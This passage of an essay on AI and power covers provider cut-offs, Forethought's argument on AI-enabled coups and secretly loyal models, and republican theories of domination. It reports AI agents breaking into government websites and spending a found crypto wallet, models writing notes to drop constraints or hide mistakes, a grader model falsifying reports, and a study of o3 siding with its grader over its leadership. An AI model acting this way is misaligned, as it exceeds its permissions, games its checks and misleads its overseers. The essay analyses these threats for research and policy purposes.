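The simplest way for a provider to exercise power is to withdraw hosted access. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and its employees had been protesting against its work for the Israeli military. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

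Microsoft had trouble knowing when to use its power because its privacy promises kept it from reading the customer's files. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the Guardian had drawn on sources with information Microsoft couldn't get. Anthropic had been in a similar position with the Department of War, whose prompts it couldn't see.

The unit seems to have found a substitute quickly. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft succeeded if it wanted to stop taking part, but probably failed if it wanted to stop the surveillance. It left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place.

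Anthropic has also withdrawn access for commercial reasons. In June 2025 it cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, the maker of a popular programming tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other sellers of Claude, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on a Google model. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July for other reasons, Cognition bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored the supply. Anthropic had avoided supplying a subsidiary of its main rival, and the cutoff had disrupted Windsurf without putting it out of business.

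In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it doesn't sell Claude, wherever the companies operate. It argued that such firms might have to share data with their governments and might use Claude to improve competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Chinese developer Zhipu promptly offered Claude's users free credit to switch to its own model.

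Some Chinese developers apparently didn't switch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. If this is correct, the ban made access harder but didn't end it, and Claude was still very useful to companies that had their own models.

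None of these customers seems to have conceded anything to the provider to regain access; they switched to an alternative, waited or cheated. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a provider's leverage was limited to what the customer would lose by using the next best alternative. The cut-offs did achieve something when the provider only wanted to stop dealing with a customer, because that didn't require the customer's cooperation.

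### Easier to refuse than to compel

In most of these disputes, holders of something valuable could reliably withhold it but had much more trouble getting others to do what they wanted. The Department of War could stop buying Claude more easily than it could make Anthropic sign, and American officials could block a chip shipment more easily than they could stop Chinese engineers from building a good model with fewer chips. Holders need only their own staff to refuse, but getting a particular result usually requires the other side to cooperate or to have no alternative.

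The clearest case of obedience was the federal agencies' response to the president's order. He offered them no chips, weights or money, and their officials were used to taking his orders. OpenAI's directors also had a formal right to be obeyed, but their employees had another employer ready to hire them. Chip counts would not have predicted either result. They are a better guide to who could have trained a competing model afterwards.

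A handful of public disputes can't show how often holders of AI resources get their way, because they leave out everyone who gave in before a dispute began, just as a count of wars leaves out countries that gave in without fighting. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. They may not have had any, or some may have shared the concerns but preferred not to find out how the Department would react.

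The appeals court's ruling has probably produced more cases of this kind. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, although the ban covers only their work for the Department. A contractor that stops will cancel its subscription and choose another model, without a lawsuit or a news story. If it does so because it knows what the Department would like, the Department has got its way there too.

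## Does AI narrow the gap between having power and using it?

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 but failed to keep him out, because hundreds of employees they needed threatened to resign. If AI systems had been doing those employees' jobs, and had kept doing them for whoever controlled the company's computers, the threat would have mattered much less. The directors' formal right to choose a chief executive would have come much closer to real power over the company. AI could have the same effect on armies and governments, but only if it replaces enough human work and does what the people who control it want.

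### The people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument in detail. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ruling a country takes the work of many people. Soldiers fight, officials carry out decisions, and workers produce the country's wealth.
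2. These people can refuse, delay or tell outsiders, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing.
3. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, together with robots, could do this work instead.
4. A leader has to win and keep people's loyalty, whereas developers could build AI systems that obey one person.
5. A leader with such systems could therefore seize or keep power with the help of very few people.

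Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, any of whom could stop it by refusing or leaking, and each has a 98% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Now suppose AI systems do the work of 95 of them. The chance that the other five all go along is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and multiplying this by the chance that the systems obey gives the chance that nothing stops the plan. If the systems are almost certain to obey, the plan will probably succeed. If the chance that they obey is only 10%, the result is about 9%, so the plotter would have done better with the 100 people.

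In practice, people don't decide independently, since soldiers often wait to see what other soldiers do. But the calculation shows that most of the obstacle posed by people who might refuse orders can disappear long before AI has replaced everyone. After that, the ability to exercise power depends almost entirely on whether the AI systems obey.

The human obstacle isn't always strong, however. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Soldiers rarely attempt coups in mature democracies, because they are loyal to their country's institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. But even in mature democracies, officials can be quick to obey. Some American agencies dropped Claude the day the president told them to, months before a judge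 ruled against most of the government's measures.

AI could also help governments use powers they already have. A tax authority might have the legal right to audit anyone but only enough inspectors to audit one taxpayer in a hundred. With cheap AI labour, it could audit everybody, or audit the government's opponents thoroughly and leave its friends alone. Forethought mentions this kind of selective enforcement as a way for an elected leader to weaken opponents without a coup. The government wouldn't need new legal powers, and each audit might be legal.

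A leader would depend on people for physical work that robots can't do. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 with mass production, but says robots need a lot of technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, the people who repair power stations and data centres could still stop a ruler whose officials and advisers were all AI systems.

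### Loyal systems, secretly loyal systems and exclusive access

Forethought describes three conditions that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely, one of which is leaders openly getting AI systems that are loyal to them personally. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots. The developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which comes first, so the robots obey illegal orders in some situations. A head of state may have ordinary reasons to want obedient robots, such as being the army's formal commander, long before thinking of a coup.

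Another danger is secret loyalty, where an AI system seems to serve its institution but works for somebody else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is most likely to arrange this. In its scenario, the executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, and eventually an army buys weapons that contain it.

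At present this would be very hard to do, because it would take a lot of technical work and the people doing it might talk. Forethought accepts that detection methods may also improve, so such a scheme is far from certain to succeed. If it succeeded, any record of holdings would be badly misleading, because the army would own the robots, store them on its bases and give them orders every day, but would discover during the coup that it had no power over them.

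The third condition is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use AI that is much better than everyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. Forethought calculates that, if AI matches the human brain's efficiency by 2030, one company might be able to run between 1 and 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but a hundredth of the lower figure is still 10 million copies.

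If AI made research much faster, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, because the leading company might make years of progress before its competitors caught up.

AI companies still have employees who notice problems. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing open models. The warning didn't change the managers' decision, but it did become public. If AI systems had been running the tests instead of employees, there might have been no warning to report.

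These conditions also reinforce one another. For example, a president with sole access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to persuade the army to buy loyal robots.

### Agents that broke rules to finish a task

The argument assumes that AI systems obey the people who are supposed to control them, but in 2026 they often didn't. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while working on a health research task.

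SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent had opened both public and non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics. The government didn't think the agent had obtained any personal information. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the government on September 10 through a public mailbox. Albanese called the delay "way too long".

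OpenAI trained and ran the model, but for weeks it didn't know what the model had done. The break-in also doesn't look like an exercise of OpenAI's power in Weber's sense, because nobody at the company seems to have wanted it.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, but the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made a payment from it without permission. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether their actions were right, then went ahead. The second concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

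Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) reports that while OpenAI was training a version of its Astra model, the model left notes 27 times telling itself to disregard its usual constraints and "feel no obligation to be subservient". An earlier model wrote notes advising itself to conceal its mistakes.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. These lists don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic warns that failure rates should be interpreted cautiously when they come from deliberate searches for interesting failures.

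In most of the OpenAI cases, the agent broke a rule to complete its task. Breaking into a website to finish a report doesn't protect anyone the way a soldier does by refusing to fire on a crowd. Someone planning a coup might welcome an agent that breaks rules to complete its task. The notes about subservience are closer to a refusal, but there is no sign that they would have stopped a plan like the one in the calculation above.

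Disobedient agents still weaken their owner's position. Altman told a journalist that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The company paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. It had as many chips as before but was less willing to use them.

Forethought considers a worse possibility for a plotter, in which the AI systems used to stage a coup only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. The plotter would have had the systems and even some obedience from them, but only for as long as it suited the systems.

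### Whose wishes a trained model follows

OpenAI trains many of its models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what its users and developer intend. But it might instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly, and as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can see the difference.

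To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents had these preferences the other way round. The measure was the difference between the two copies:

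gap = P(model does x | grader wants x, leadership doesn't) − P(model does x | leadership wants x, grader doesn't)

The gap is 1 if the model always sides with the grader, −1 if it always sides with the leadership, and 0 if their wishes make no difference.

The researchers began with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across 14 programming tests. When the researchers left out the grader and tested conflicts between users, the leadership and an invented EU law, the results changed much less from version to version.

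In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | If it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | If it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

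The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the invented documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

The measure is very close to Dahl's formula for power with Nagel's suggested change, since it compares what the parties want instead of what they do. It also fits Weber's "even against resistance", because the company's leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader, a scoring program, rewards. By this measure, the grader's advantage over the leadership rose from 0.16 to 0.78 during training. When the two conflicted, the late version usually did what the grader rewarded.

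The result has limits. The public never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have reduced the effect. On two of the four main programming tests, the evidence for an increase was mixed, and the researchers don't know why. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and the method gave the wrong answer in some tests of the model trained to please users.

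The method did pick out a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 before it was trained to cheat.

A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a model for a random odd number. Stray text next to the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

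A grader is software with no will of its own. Its designers get their way through it if it measures what they want, but if it has mistakes, the model may learn to do something nobody wanted. Forlini reports that the grader in the hospital case didn't consistently flag the agent's behaviour as a problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's agents learned to cheat this way, because a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it. More recently, OpenAI disclosed that one of the models it uses as a grader had tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings.

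### Systems that refuse

If AI replaces the people who might have refused to help with a coup, developers could try to build that refusal into the AI. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, takes this approach. It says that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and that AI might remove this check. It therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" such a plan requires and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It forbids Claude from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether the process is fair and open and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account.

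The constitution also asks Claude not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining, even if Anthropic behaves very badly, though Claude may stop helping. This makes sense because a system that fights correction would be dangerous if its judgement were wrong. But it also means that whoever controls the training could produce a version that doesn't refuse. A general who dismisses one disobedient officer still has to deal with the next, while a developer could retrain a single model and replace every copy. Claude's refusals therefore restrain its users much more than they restrain Anthropic. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

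Another proposal is to make AI agents follow the law even when their operators order them to break it. Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars argued for this "law-following AI" in 2025. They worried about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will break the law for their principals, and thought these would be especially dangerous in government. Forethought recommends a similar rule, along with explicit bans on things that might be legal, such as inserting secret loyalties into another AI system.

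An agent that follows the law must still work out what the law requires. In 2026, two federal courts disagreed about Hegseth's measures against Anthropic, under two laws with similar purposes. An AI system in charge of the Department's purchasing would have had to decide whether to carry out his order months before either court's final ruling. A system that refused every order of doubtful legality would be of little use to any government, but if it accepted every order with a plausible legal argument, a leader could use another AI system to write the arguments.

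There is also a democratic objection to AI that refuses orders. An elected government may have good reason not to want a private company's views on legitimacy built into the software its officials use. The Pentagon made much the same point about Claude. A human official who refuses an order also has personal views, but thousands of officials have different views and can argue with one another. Thousands of copies of one model would probably refuse the same order for the same reason, even if that reason is mistaken.

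It is hard to know whether a model would really refuse. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people and language models to cheat on someone else's behalf. The models carried out openly dishonest instructions much more often than the people did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The researchers tested models from 2024 on ordinary cheating, so this is only weak evidence about whether a newer model would help with a coup.

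The o3 results also suggest that passing such a test may be weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real coup. A model might refuse to help when the prompt looks like a test that rewards refusals, and behave differently when the prompt doesn't. The requests in a real coup might also look innocent individually. Legal lobbying can be part of an attempt to seize power, and searching for a weakness in a computer system is the same task whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Forethought therefore recommends that developers log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns, and that several independent groups test the models.

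In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggested that the technique from the o3 study might also help with secret loyalties, but said they hadn't explored the idea much.

### Owner, designer and user

In practice, the "holder" of an AI system may be several parties, although this section has so far mostly described one person. One company may own the computers, another may have trained the model, a contractor may decide what the model is allowed to do, and an official may give it instructions.

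In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) applies Weber to AI agents in organisations. An organisation's documents set out who may decide what, but they can't guarantee that anybody will obey. Shariff argues that AI agents don't remove this difference. An agent with no ambition of its own is a "perfect instrument" for the people who choose its objective, set its limits and control the data it uses to check its permissions, so power moves to them. Organisations may not notice, because these choices are spread among engineers, buyers and the supplier's default settings.

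Shariff gives the example, taken from earlier work on company policies, of a treasurer who pays invoices but needs the department head's consent for anything over $500. If the company gives this job to an AI agent, and the engineer who installs it keeps the supplier's default limit of $5,000, department heads lose their say over invoices between $500 and $5,000. Nobody decided that they should, and the written policy still gives them a veto.

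But the engineer's power over these payments may not last. If the finance director discovers the mistake and asks for the limit to be changed to $500, the engineer will probably change it. Whoever configures an agent has power in Weber's sense only if the configuration survives someone else's objection. It is likely to survive when nobody else understands the settings or is allowed to see them. Shariff recommends that an independent body, such as an internal audit team or a board committee, check who controls an agent's design. The proposal would limit the authority of technology executives, and Shariff admits to a professional interest in holding such a post. Nobody has tested the framework yet.

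Shariff also assumes that agents have no tendencies apart from the objective people give them. But OpenAI's agents had learned, without their designers intending it, to keep going when the proper way of finishing a task was blocked. This makes the designers' power less complete than Shariff suggests, but it doesn't give that power to anyone else, including the user who asked for health research, who didn't want a break-in either.

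Suppose a minister tells an AI system to stop welfare payments to a region that votes for the opposition. The model may refuse because of its training. The contractor may have set up the system so that it can't stop payments without a judge's approval. The company that owns the computers could switch them off. Each of them might block the minister, but none could make the system carry out a different policy without help from the others. If the minister can replace the contractor in a month and the model in a year, these obstacles only cause delay, although a year may be long enough for an election to be held or a case to reach court.

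### When the gap closes

The gap between holding AI systems and having power would be smallest if one person owned the computers, controlled the training and gave the orders, and the systems reliably did what that person wanted. In the example, the minister would get fairly close by downloading a model's weights, having loyal engineers remove its safeguards and running it on the ministry's own machines. No outside company could then refuse, and although the engineers could, the minister would need to win over only a few of them.

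Even then, the minister would have power only over matters that the ministry's own work can settle. The ministry could stop payments, but its work alone couldn't win the region's votes or make a foreign supplier deliver more chips. Similarly, an AI company that replaced its entire staff with AI would no longer face strikes, but it would still need an export licence and an electricity supply.

If different people continue to own, train and instruct AI systems, some power will probably move to those who shape the systems' behaviour, such as the people who write a model's constitution or an engineer who revises a grader. The engineer may own no chips and give no orders to users' agents, yet affect what all those agents do next year.

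## Is concentrated power a wrong or a danger even if it is never used?

A minister who owned the computers, controlled the AI's training and gave it its orders might never use it against anyone. Welfare payments and elections would continue, and critics would publish what they liked. Many people would say that nothing had gone wrong. Republican philosophers (named after the Roman republic, not a modern party) would say that the citizens had already lost their freedom, because they could live as they pleased only as long as the minister allowed it.

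### The kind master

The standard example is a slave whose master lets him do whatever he wants. The slave may go for years without an order or a beating, but the master can change her mind at any time. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, quote the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man".

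The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive this view. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent dominates a person if it has the power to interfere at will in that person's choices. An agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A kind master is less likely than a cruel one to interfere with her slave's choices but is just as able to, so her slave is better off but no freer.

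What Pettit calls "domination" is closer to Weber's "power" than to Weber's "domination", because it requires no command or obedience. "Republican domination" is therefore a safer name for it. The concept also goes further than the point about anticipated reactions, because Pettit considers a slave unfree even if he fears nothing, doesn't change his behavior, and doesn't know he has a master.

According to Pettit, people under someone's power have two separate grounds for concern. One is the chance that the powerful person will interfere, which makes the power a danger and shrinks as that person becomes kinder. The other is being under the power at all, which makes it a wrong however kind the person is. A perfectly reliable kind master therefore does wrong without being much of a danger. Power can also be dangerous without being a wrong of this kind, because Pettit thinks an agent must know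 what it can do in order to dominate anyone. A company that didn't know its model could shut down a city's electricity would be dangerous to the city without dominating it.

Republicans don't object to all power. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), mainly a critique of Pettit, illustrates this with a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at once, the friend is interfering, but on the drinker's terms, so republicans don't count it as domination. Citizens are supposed to control their government in a similar way, through elections, courts and, if necessary, resistance.

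Pettit also limits the complaint to the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to live well in their society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear the other's power or defer to it. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that the liberties people need to function as equals increasingly depend on AI systems, even if access to a chatbot doesn't sound like a basic liberty. This seems right for someone whose bank, employer and welfare office all use the same model to screen applications, but much less so for someone who uses it to plan holidays.

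### Three masters who might agree

If the mere ability to interfere is enough to dominate someone, it is hard to see who would ever be free. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. In one version, the first master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind. The slave depends on each kind master not changing her mind, so Simpson says both dominate him. In another version, all three are kind. Two of them would now have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still has reason to flatter them, and only their goodwill protects him. Pettit doesn't accept goodwill as protection when there is a single master, so Simpson thinks Pettit can't accept it here either.

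But then any group that could combine against a person dominates that person. In a village of 50 people where any two could overpower a third, each villager would have 1,176 collective masters, one for every pair among the other 49. A police force wouldn't help, since its officers could combine too.

Simpson adds that republicans can't dismiss such groups as merely possible, because they rely on one themselves. They say the people keep the government in check by being able to rise against it, although the people aren't ordinarily organised to do so. If an unorganised people can resist a government, it can also overpower any one citizen. If it can't resist, the government dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible either way.

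Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misidentified the wrong, and that people object to standing beneath someone else in a social hierarchy. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) compares the two views using the example of a gentle giant who could do what he liked to a community but has no wish to, and who moves to a nearby hill to live alone. Republicans say he dominates the community even from the hill, while Kolodny says nobody is his inferior because he doesn't use the difference in power.

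Kolodny's verdict is easier to accept about the giant, or about a company that locks a dangerous model in a vault and never runs it, than about a powerful party who stays in the village. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If the problem is inferiority, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning and not using the power the law gives him. Republicans would insist on changing the law, and they seem right in this case, since Nora would otherwise have to hope that his good intentions lasted.

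Kolodny has another objection that matters more for AI. Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* describes a boss who has good enough business reasons either to fire or to keep an employee, and tells him, "Unless you wash my car, you're fired." The employee wasn't entitled to keep the job, so in Kolodny's view the boss hasn't made the employee's choices worse than they had to be. The boss has clearly wronged him, but not by interfering with him. Icardi replies that the employee could previously keep his job without washing the car and now can't, which looks like an ordinary threat. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny responds that this misrepresents the example.

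Providers of hosted access usually have the same kind of power as a boss. Suppose a provider may end a contract with 30 days' notice and tells a customer to drop a competing product or lose access. If interference means leaving people with less than they are entitled to, the provider hasn't interfered, because it never owed the customer access beyond the notice period. Kolodny's theory covers the case more easily, since the power to withhold goods can put one person beneath another. But Kolodny also holds that only human beings can be anyone's superior, so the complaint would have to be against the provider's executives or founders rather than the company.

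### What it takes to combine

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply to Simpson that a group has power only if it is ready to act. They describe a woman who jogs through a park past many houses. Any two residents could attack her together, though none could alone. But even if two of them want to, they can't unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a time and place to meet. In a decent society, neither can safely ask around for a partner.

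Their contrasting case is a Black customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help remove him. They have made no agreement, but because they are ready to act, they dominate him even if they leave him alone. The same test explains how the people can check a government without threatening every citizen. It may be common knowledge that many others would back a protest against a stolen election, while nobody expects support for an attack on a random neighbour.

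Ingham and Lovett put the argument into a simple model. Let *v* be how much A wants to stop B from doing something, and *c* the burden on A of interfering. A interferes if *v* is at least as large as *c*. A slave owner may only have to walk across a hot lawn to speak to the foreman, while somebody who locks up a housemate faces a long prison sentence. The law protects the housemate by raising *c*, even if *v* stays the same.

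Now suppose it takes two people to stop B. If both act, each gains *v* − *c*. If only one acts, that person loses *c* and achieves nothing. With *v* = 10 and *c* = 3, each gets 7 if both act, −3 for acting alone, and 0 if neither acts. Each will therefore act if they expect the other to. But if they expect each other not to act, neither will, even if *v* is a million. In that case they don't have the power to stop B, however much they want to.

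The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute could in theory all refuse to serve the same customer. They already dominate that customer on Simpson's reading of republicanism, but not on Lovett and Pettit's, as long as they have no common plan and each would welcome the business the others turned away. On the second reading, the customer would be dominated if a trade body could tell all five whom to refuse, even if it never named anyone.

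This reply defends republican theory by pointing to how hard it is to get people to act together, but a general with obedient AI systems would avoid much of that difficulty. By republican standards, replacing officers with such systems would therefore turn a group that might combine into a single agent that is ready to act, and citizens would be less free from the day the systems were working. Citizens would also be less able to resist if the systems could identify protesters before they found each other.

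Some kinds of hostility are so unlikely that it would be silly to call people unfree because a neighbour might have them. Ingham and Lovett's test for domination is whether anyone would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the person with power was not hostile in that way. Nobody would change their plans on hearing that a housemate isn't willing to go to prison to keep them indoors, so the housemate doesn't dominate them. By the same test, a husband with the legal right to forbid his wife to work dominates her even if he would never use it. She may be sure that he wouldn't, but employers aren't, so they don't try to recruit her and she has less reason to train. She and they would act differently if everybody knew that he would never object.

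The test works quite well for AI. Many businesses keep an account with a second model provider. If they would cancel it once they knew for certain that the first provider would never use its position against them, then the first provider's present goodwill isn't enough protection. Some would keep the second account anyway in case of breakdowns, so an analyst would have to ask businesses why they have one.

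The republican replies don't settle everything. Lovett and Pettit admit that Simpson's slave may have good reason to fear three masters who could easily get together, but they say the masters don't dominate him yet and he fears that they will. The slave would flatter them just as carefully in either case, so it isn't obvious why the distinction should matter to him. What people guard against also depends partly on how likely they think it is, so probability tends to matter even though it was supposed not to. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen 2023) concludes that republican freedom might be possible but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

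### Search results and car leases

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) makes a similar argument about automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others, by deciding what those others may know, what they may have and what options they have. Lazar measures this power by how much it can affect someone, how much of that person's life it reaches, and how many people are subject to it. AI can increase all three. A bank that once had to chase a missed payment on a car lease can now have software disable the car automatically. The head of a company whose software advises judges on bail can affect thousands of cases in many places by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

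Lazar argues that good results aren't enough to justify such power. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace infections, and Google and Apple chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't feed into manual contact tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the choice belonged to public health authorities. In Lazar's view, whoever exercises power should pursue justified ends, have the authority to decide, and follow proper procedures, such as giving reasons and allowing appeals.

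Lazar's objections resemble Pettit's, but they concern the fact that "power is being exercised at all", whereas Pettit's slave has a complaint even if his master never uses his power. For many AI services the difference hardly matters. A search engine has to put some result first, so its owner exercises power with every search, whether or not anybody meant to favour one side. It does matter for unused power, such as the power that comes from having spare chips or withholding a model. Lazar gives less reason to object to that, though he also tells developers to ask whether they should have such power at all.

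As You On AI Field Guide's *Artificial Power* summarises him, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh makes the claim about concentration most directly: it is an affront to freedom for a few private firms to hold the data, compute and models, even if they currently use their power benignly. *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) also draws on the republican tradition, but its subject is democracy. People broadly agree that AI should serve the common good but not on what that is, and Coeckelbergh criticises the tendency to treat a political question as a technical one.

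As summarised, the claim about freedom assumes too quickly that large holdings give their owner power over people. By Pettit's test, the owner of a warehouse full of chips dominates people only if it can interfere with their basic liberties, knows this, and faces no adequate check. A firm with a tenth of the world's AI compute and four eager competitors may be unable to dominate anybody, while a small contractor that runs the only system for paying benefits in one region might do so easily.

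### What the law forbids and what it only watches

Legislators and courts in several fields have had to decide whether unused power alone justifies acting against its holder, and their answers differ.

| Rule | Operative words | Is unused power enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, section 2 | "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" | No |
| EU treaty, Article 102 | "Any abuse by one or more undertakings of a dominant position" | No |
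| US securities rules, Rule 12b-2 | "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" | Yes, to count as control |
| US foreign-investment rules, section 800.208 | "the power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised" | Yes, and the text spells it out |
| EU Merger Regulation, Article 3 | "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" | Yes, to count as control |

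In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that "the mere possession of monopoly power" does not violate the Sherman Act without anticompetitive conduct. It reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, attracts talented people and encourages them to take the risks that lead to innovation. A company that gets far ahead by building a better model therefore hasn't broken this law.

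The EU's Court of Justice defines dominance in terms Weber might have recognised, as the power to behave to an appreciable extent independently of competitors, customers and consumers. In *Michelin* (1983), it said that holding such a position is not in itself grounds for reproach, but that it brings a "special responsibility" not to harm competition. Dominant firms must therefore avoid some conduct that is legal for smaller rivals. Article 102 also lists unfair prices as a possible abuse, so a dominant firm in Europe can break the law by charging too much, which *Trinko* allows in the United States.

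The securities rules, by contrast, are meant to tell investors who could decide what a company does, since that person may prefer to stay in the background. Congress left "control" undefined in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 because, a House committee explained, nobody could foresee all the ways of exerting it. The regulator later defined it broadly, to cover votes, contracts and anything else that gives the power to direct a company. Under this definition, Anthropic's trust might count as controlling the company because it elects most of the board, even if it never opposes the founders.

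Liability under the same Act depends more on conduct. A person who controls a company is liable for its violations unless that person acted in good faith and didn't induce them. Federal appeals courts disagree about how much someone must have used their control before the question of liability arises.

The foreign-investment rules go furthest. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It often does so before the purchase is complete, when the buyer has had no chance to use its influence. Because the rules cover power "whether or not exercised", the government doesn't have to wait for the buyer to use it. A hostile buyer could also behave well for years, and if it then copied a chip design or a model's weights, cancelling the purchase wouldn't undo that. The rules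 don't treat every veto as control, though. For example, a minority investor can have the right to block a sale of all the company's assets without being treated as controlling the company, because that right only protects the investor's money.

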